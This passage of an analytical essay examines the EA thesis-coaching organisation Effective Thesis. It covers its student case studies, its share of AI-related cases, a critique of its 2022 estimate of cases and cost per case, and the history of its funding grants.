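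The same report also describes a medical student who was hesitating between biosecurity and the measurement of happiness, and who chose biosecurity after coaching. He then spent six months at Stanford as a visiting researcher, raised more than $50,000 and presented his work on flu deaths at the US Centers for Disease Control. The coaching may have helped him commit to biosecurity, but he had been planning the fellowship before he contacted Effective Thesis, so not everything he went on to do was a result of the coaching.

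The claimed benefit to Jin Qian, a PhD student working on wildlife in China's food systems, is smaller and may be easier to believe. Her coach told her about the Animal Welfare Fund, which then gave her a grant. She was already involved in EA but thought she probably would not have heard of the fund otherwise. Her coach had also helped with the PhD proposal that won her a university scholarship.

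Koen Schoenmakers' story is the most useful for judging whether students stay with an early topic. He wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on a question from a global priorities research agenda that he found on the Effective Thesis website. The site also led him to read about a Stanford biosecurity lab, where he later interned during a master's in psychology. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with EA, then funded his early-career work on biosecurity. By the 2022 report, he had changed fields again and accepted a PhD place in moral psychology at Harvard.

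He thinks the Stanford position helped him get into Harvard, so Effective Thesis may well have affected his career through credentials and contacts. But he did not stay in the field of his thesis. Schoenmakers also told Effective Thesis that it had probably helped him in the selection interviews, but that he couldn't judge the impact because "I don't know which candidate I beat out". If the runner-up would have done nearly as well, his place benefited the world much less than it benefited him. The same problem applies to every internship and fellowship on the list, including the logic student's place at PIBBSS.

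### How many of the cases are about AI

Many students come to Effective Thesis with an interest in AI. In 2019 it knew the preferred cause of 79 applicants. Of these, 16 were interested in technical AI safety and 13 in AI governance, which together make 37% if no student appears in both groups. Fifteen were interested in animal welfare and 12 in global priorities research, but among the best cases that year, global priorities research and animal welfare were the most common interests.

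The 2021 evaluation has a similar pattern. The numbers of people below are converted from the percentages Effective Thesis published for its 36 best cases.

| Cause | Share of best cases | People | Share of 2020 applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global priorities research | 28% | 10 | 11% | 7% |
| AI governance or policy | 14% | 5 | 10% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 11% | 4 | 5% | 6% |
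| Biosecurity | 8% | 3 | 4% | 3% |
| Improving institutional decision-making | 6% | 2 | 6% | 3% |
| AI safety/governance | 3% | 1 | 13% | 9% |

About 6 of the 36 cases were therefore in AI, and at least 5 of those were in governance or policy. The remaining case was labelled "AI safety/governance", which could cover either kind of work, so the list may not have included any technical AI safety cases. This is odd, because the mathematics student from the report on 2019 seems to be one. He may be the person with the "AI safety/governance" label.

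Within the six causes, AI accounts for 44% of applicants but only 24% of the best cases. If the best cases had matched the applicants, about 11 of the 25 people in the table would have been in AI, not 6. AI's share is similar among all applicants (15%) and all the best cases (17%), but the six causes together cover only 34% of applicants and 70% of the cases, probably because Effective Thesis did not know what many applicants were interested in.

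Effective Thesis did not explain the gap. It may come from how staff chose the cases, since a student who arrives already set on AI safety is unlikely to show a large counterfactual effect. Technical careers might also take longer to show results, and the numbers are small enough that relabelling two or three people would change the comparison.

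## Estimates of total impact and cost, and how funders judged the work

Effective Thesis has twice estimated what it costs to change a student's path. In 2018 Janku and Kulveit divided the project's £5,400 budget by the 12 students who were writing on topics from its list, which gave about £450 per "trajectory change". In 2022 the organisation estimated a cost of about $1,200 for each student it had helped in an important way.

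The £450 per student leaves out the team's own labour, about 1,500 hours. Valuing those hours at £10 each would raise the cost to about £1,700 per student. Janku and Kulveit expected each student to spend 200–300 hours on the thesis, or roughly two hours of student research for each hour of the team's work. That is a decent return for a first year, but "trajectory change" is too strong a term for a student writing on a listed topic. Some of the 12 might have picked a similar topic anyway, and most had not yet finished a thesis, let alone started a career.

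### How 9 cases became 135

Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation* (2022) makes a more ambitious estimate. It starts from the students on the organisation's list of high-impact cases and calculates a cost per case in five steps.

1. Staff found 9 short-term cases among people who had applied between June 2021 and June 2022, all of them through the survey.
2. Only about a fifth of engaged users had replied to the survey, so staff multiplied by 5, which gives 45.
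3. Only a third of the people helped that year had reached their thesis deadline, so staff multiplied by 3, which gives 135.
4. About 53% of earlier short-term cases had become long-term ones, so staff expected 71 long-term cases from the 135.
5. Spending of about $160,000 then comes to roughly $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term case.

Rounding the response rate raises the total slightly. With the exact rate of 21.6%, it would be about 126. More importantly, more than nine in ten of these people had never been identified by staff.

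The total is also hard to believe. It equals 46% of the year's 294 coaching applicants, or 27% of the 501 new applicants to all services, although Effective Thesis assumes that most of its impact comes from a small number of cases. Of the 72 coaching applicants who replied to the survey, at most 11 (15%) were on the list of new short-term cases, and people who reply are probably more satisfied than the rest.

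### The people who did not reply

Multiplying by 5 assumes that people who didn't answer the survey were as likely to be high-impact cases as people who did. A year earlier, Effective Thesis had guessed instead that there was little undetected impact among non-respondents.

In 2022 Effective Thesis tried to allow for the difference by using the response rate among engaged users, but this only lowered the factor from 5.6 to 4.6. Elsewhere in the same evaluation, it thought that the people it had influenced most were particularly likely to stay in touch and perhaps fill in the form. If so, the 9 known cases are a much larger share of the total than one in five.

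The staff's other searches, among contacts and lists of prize-winners, also suggest that the factor of 5 is too high. If it were right, there would have been about 36 more cases to find among students who had reached their deadline, but these searches added no short-term cases from that year's applicants. This isn't conclusive, since students who got help so recently had little time to win anything.

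Some cases are surely missing, though. If non-respondents were high-impact cases a quarter as often as respondents, the right factor would be about 2 and the total would be 54. If no cases were missing, the total would be 27, at about $5,900 each.

### The students who had not finished

Effective Thesis multiplied by 3 because, by its account, it could only record a case once a student had filled in the form it sent around the thesis deadline. But the 2022 survey also went to students who had not finished, and they made up 40 of the 72 coaching applicants who replied. One of the published cases, the logic student who got into the PIBBSS fellowship, seems to have still been working on the master's degree. If unfinished students could already be counted as cases, the factor of 3 is much too high.

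A few more would presumably have become cases later, and their number can be roughly estimated from earlier applicants. During 2021–22, 81 students who had applied before June 2021 reached their thesis deadline, and the 2022 list has only 2 new short-term cases from people who applied that early. At the same rate, the 216 newer coaching applicants whose deadlines fell outside the year would add about 5 cases, raising the known total from 9 to 14 rather than 27.

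Staff may have already listed the most promising of the 81 in previous years, which would make this comparison too pessimistic. But if so, strong cases often show up before the deadline, which is itself a reason not to multiply by 3.

### Which effects last

The 53% conversion rate comes from 19 long-term cases out of 36. Of the 36, 31 were short-term cases from earlier reports, and 15 of those (48%) had lasted. Staff added the other 5 because they had discovered that those people's paths still showed an effect. Such cases raise the rate automatically, since staff would not have added them if the effect had faded.

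Using 48% lowers the estimate only slightly, from 71 long-term cases to 65, and the true rate may be higher, because some of the 31 may not have been out of university long enough to count. Applying either rate to the 135 is more questionable. Staff had picked the 31 for their promise and kept in touch with them, and there is little reason to expect students whom staff never noticed to do equally well.

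The numbers also don't quite add up, since 15 and 5 make 20, not 19. The same slip may explain why the summary lists 16 new cases and the main text lists 15. Staff found 11 new short-term cases, so the total is 15 or 16 depending on whether they found 4 or 5 new long-term ones. The summary also gives 134 short-term cases, while the main text gives 135. These discrepancies don't change the conclusions.

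Staff found 11 new cases in the 2021 evaluation and 15 in 2022, an increase of only 36%, even though they searched harder in 2022 and coaching applications rose by 69%. This gives no sign that the service was getting better, but it doesn't prove that it was getting worse, since some results take more than a year to appear.

### What a case costs and what it is worth

The table shows how much the result depends on the two factors. All rows use Effective Thesis' own spending and conversion rate.

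| Assumption | Short-term cases | Cost of each | Long-term cases | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors (the published estimate) | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| Factor of 5 only | 45 | $3,600 | 24 | $6,700 |
| Factor of 3 only | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,200 |
| Neither (known cases only) | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $33,700 |

The truth is probably between the second row and the last. The last row is too harsh because it assumes that staff found everyone, and the first is right only if two generous assumptions both hold.

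Effective Thesis nevertheless described its cost of $2,250 per long-term case as an upper bound, arguing that website readers it could not trace must add to the impact. But it had also conceded that its estimate of 135 cases was "perhaps still a bit inflated", and it left readers to decide by how much. If the number of cases is too high, $2,250 is too low to be an upper bound.

Website readers could raise the total from 27 to 135 only if many of them had become high-impact cases without telling anyone. The site had 18,723 new visitors that year, and about 4,900 of them stayed for more than a minute. Roughly 1 in 45 of those 4,900 would have had to be an unreported case. Even among people who had applied for coaching, staff knew of only 1 in 33 who became high-impact cases.

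The spending figure is also a bit low. It leaves out the time of outside experts and of volunteers, who contributed about a quarter of a full-time job. It also covers three months in which staff were on low salaries. Effective Thesis expected to need $316,200 in the following year to keep developing its services at the same pace and run workshops on research skills. This would roughly double its spending, so each case would cost about twice as much unless the number of cases doubled too.

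Whether these costs are good value depends on what a case is worth. Effective Thesis suggested that each long-term case might add "a couple of extra years" of research on an important problem. It thought this research was probably worth at least ten times the cost, even valued only at the researcher's salary. For example, two years at $50,000 a year would be worth $100,000, or 44 times the published cost of a long-term case and about three times the cost in the most pessimistic row of the table.

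So the estimate could be off by a factor of 15 and the service could still be worth paying for. The assumption about extra years matters more. A long-term case is a person whose path still shows some influence a year or so later, which is much less than two years of research that would not otherwise have happened. Several of the people counted as AI safety cases were already heading for the field. Effective Thesis also aims at students who would become researchers anyway, so it adds the difference in value between two research topics, not a researcher's whole salary. If that difference is small, or if a friend or supervisor deserves half the credit, the row with the harshest assumptions no longer looks like good value.

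### Small grants in 2019 and 2020

Outside judgements of Effective Thesis come mostly from funders in the EA movement. The EA Meta Fund, which later became the EA Infrastructure Fund, was the first to publish its reasons. Its *July 2019* (2019) reports a $10,000 grant to Effective Thesis, the smallest of nine in that round. The fund's managers expected the grant's "experimental value" to exceed its direct impact, so they made it mainly to find out whether the idea worked.

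The funders liked that 1 to 3 hours of an experienced researcher's time could influence about 300 hours of a student's work. This ratio makes coaching look better than it is, because the student would have spent the 300 hours on some thesis anyway. The funders were also impressed that Effective Thesis had 44 coaches, who could take on at least twice as many students.

The managers wrote that in the best cases so far, future researchers had substantially changed their focus primarily because of Effective Thesis. Most of the published stories don't support a claim that strong, and the managers did not name the students or explain how they had checked. They also gave figures for applications and coached students, but these presumably came from Effective Thesis, so the grant doesn't independently confirm them. The managers had considered risks and reservations but left them out of their public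 write-ups, so readers saw only the arguments in favour.

A year later the fund gave Effective Thesis $20,000 as an "exit grant". In the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020), the managers wrote that they had a positive impression of many aspects of the project but thought a network of volunteers might run it better than a single full-time manager. The grant gave Janku six months to scale the project down or find other funders. This is the least favourable decision on record, but the managers' doubts were about how to run the project, and they did not report finding that coaching didn't work.

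Janku did get $15,000 that year from another funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, after a grant round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Six people advised the funders, under rules that favour projects at least one adviser is excited about, and the Fund points out that the resulting grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Tallinn's grant therefore suggests only that at least one adviser liked Effective Thesis.

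### The larger grants of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund funded Effective Thesis again, with $239,200, twelve times the exit grant. Michael Aird, the guest manager who evaluated the application, considered the organisation's impact to date "decent but not amazing", though he thought its track record was reasonable for its low budget and its plans were pretty good (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). He made any further funding depend on its progress.

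This is the most informative of the funders' statements about impact, because Aird was judging past results and had no obvious reason to play down an organisation he wanted to fund. It is still one person's overall impression, and he gave no figures to support it. Effective Thesis also thanked Aird for commenting on a draft of the 2022 evaluation but did not publish his comments, so we can't tell whether he found the estimate of 135 cases convincing.

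The grant paid for the equivalent of three full-time staff, only a year after the fund had suggested handing the project to volunteers. Aird's published reasons do not explain the change of mind, but the fund had become more generous in the meantime. Daniel and colleagues reported that it was on course to give away more than 2.7 times as much in 2021 as in 2020. In the round that included Effective Thesis, it approved 71% of the applications it evaluated in full, so an organisation did not have to be exceptional to get a grant. The fund's own managers thought that rate seemed high at first glance.

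The largest grant appears to be $303,000 from the same fund in October 2022. This amount is less certain than the earlier ones because the fund's report on that period does not mention the grant. In *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) explained that the fund had stopped prioritizing detailed reports because its managers were short of time, and had launched a database with basic information instead. So no published reasons show whether Effective Thesis had made the progress Aird wanted to see, or whether the managers relied on the estimate of 135 cases.

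### The cuts of 2023 and the later directors

The $303,000 was close to the $316,200 that Effective Thesis had said it needed for one year. Before that year ended, it cut its staff from 5.5 full-time equivalents to 1.75. Joel Christoph, who became director in 2023, attributed the cut to "funding constraints". He said this on the crowdfunding site Manifund, where he had so far raised $500 for a database of research questions.

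Money was short throughout the EA movement at the time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. The EA Infrastructure Fund approved 51% of the applications it fully evaluated in 2022, and Barnes and Zhang reported that this fell to 43% in the first months of 2023. *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported a rate of 28% for June 2023 to March 2024.

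It is unclear whether Effective Thesis applied to the fund again and, if so, why it was unsuccessful, so the cut is as hard to interpret as the grants. A project of the same quality could have got money easily in 2021 but none in late 2023.

In the same discussion on Manifund, Christoph told a potential donor that Effective Thesis had given one-to-one coaching, its main service, to over 2,000 students. That is about four times the number in his late 2024 appeal and on the organisation's website. He may have confused the number of students coached with the larger number "supported" by all services.

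Janku had by then stepped down after six years as director, according to Effective Thesis' *Meet our team*, and joined the board. Christoph handed over to Hana McMahon-Cole in 2024, and Effective Thesis' website now lists Christine PX Tan as executive director. Nobody repeated the 2022 evaluation, possibly because the organization had three new directors in about three years and started that period with a staff of fewer than two.

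Effective Thesis has since gained a much larger funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes a fund for effective giving and careers that has made over 60 grants totalling more than $30 million since 2022. Effective Thesis is one of two programmes the fund supports in its area; the other is a fellowship for economics PhD students. The fund also pays for research on how to evaluate the impact of career programmes, but no independent evaluation of Effective Thesis appears to be public.
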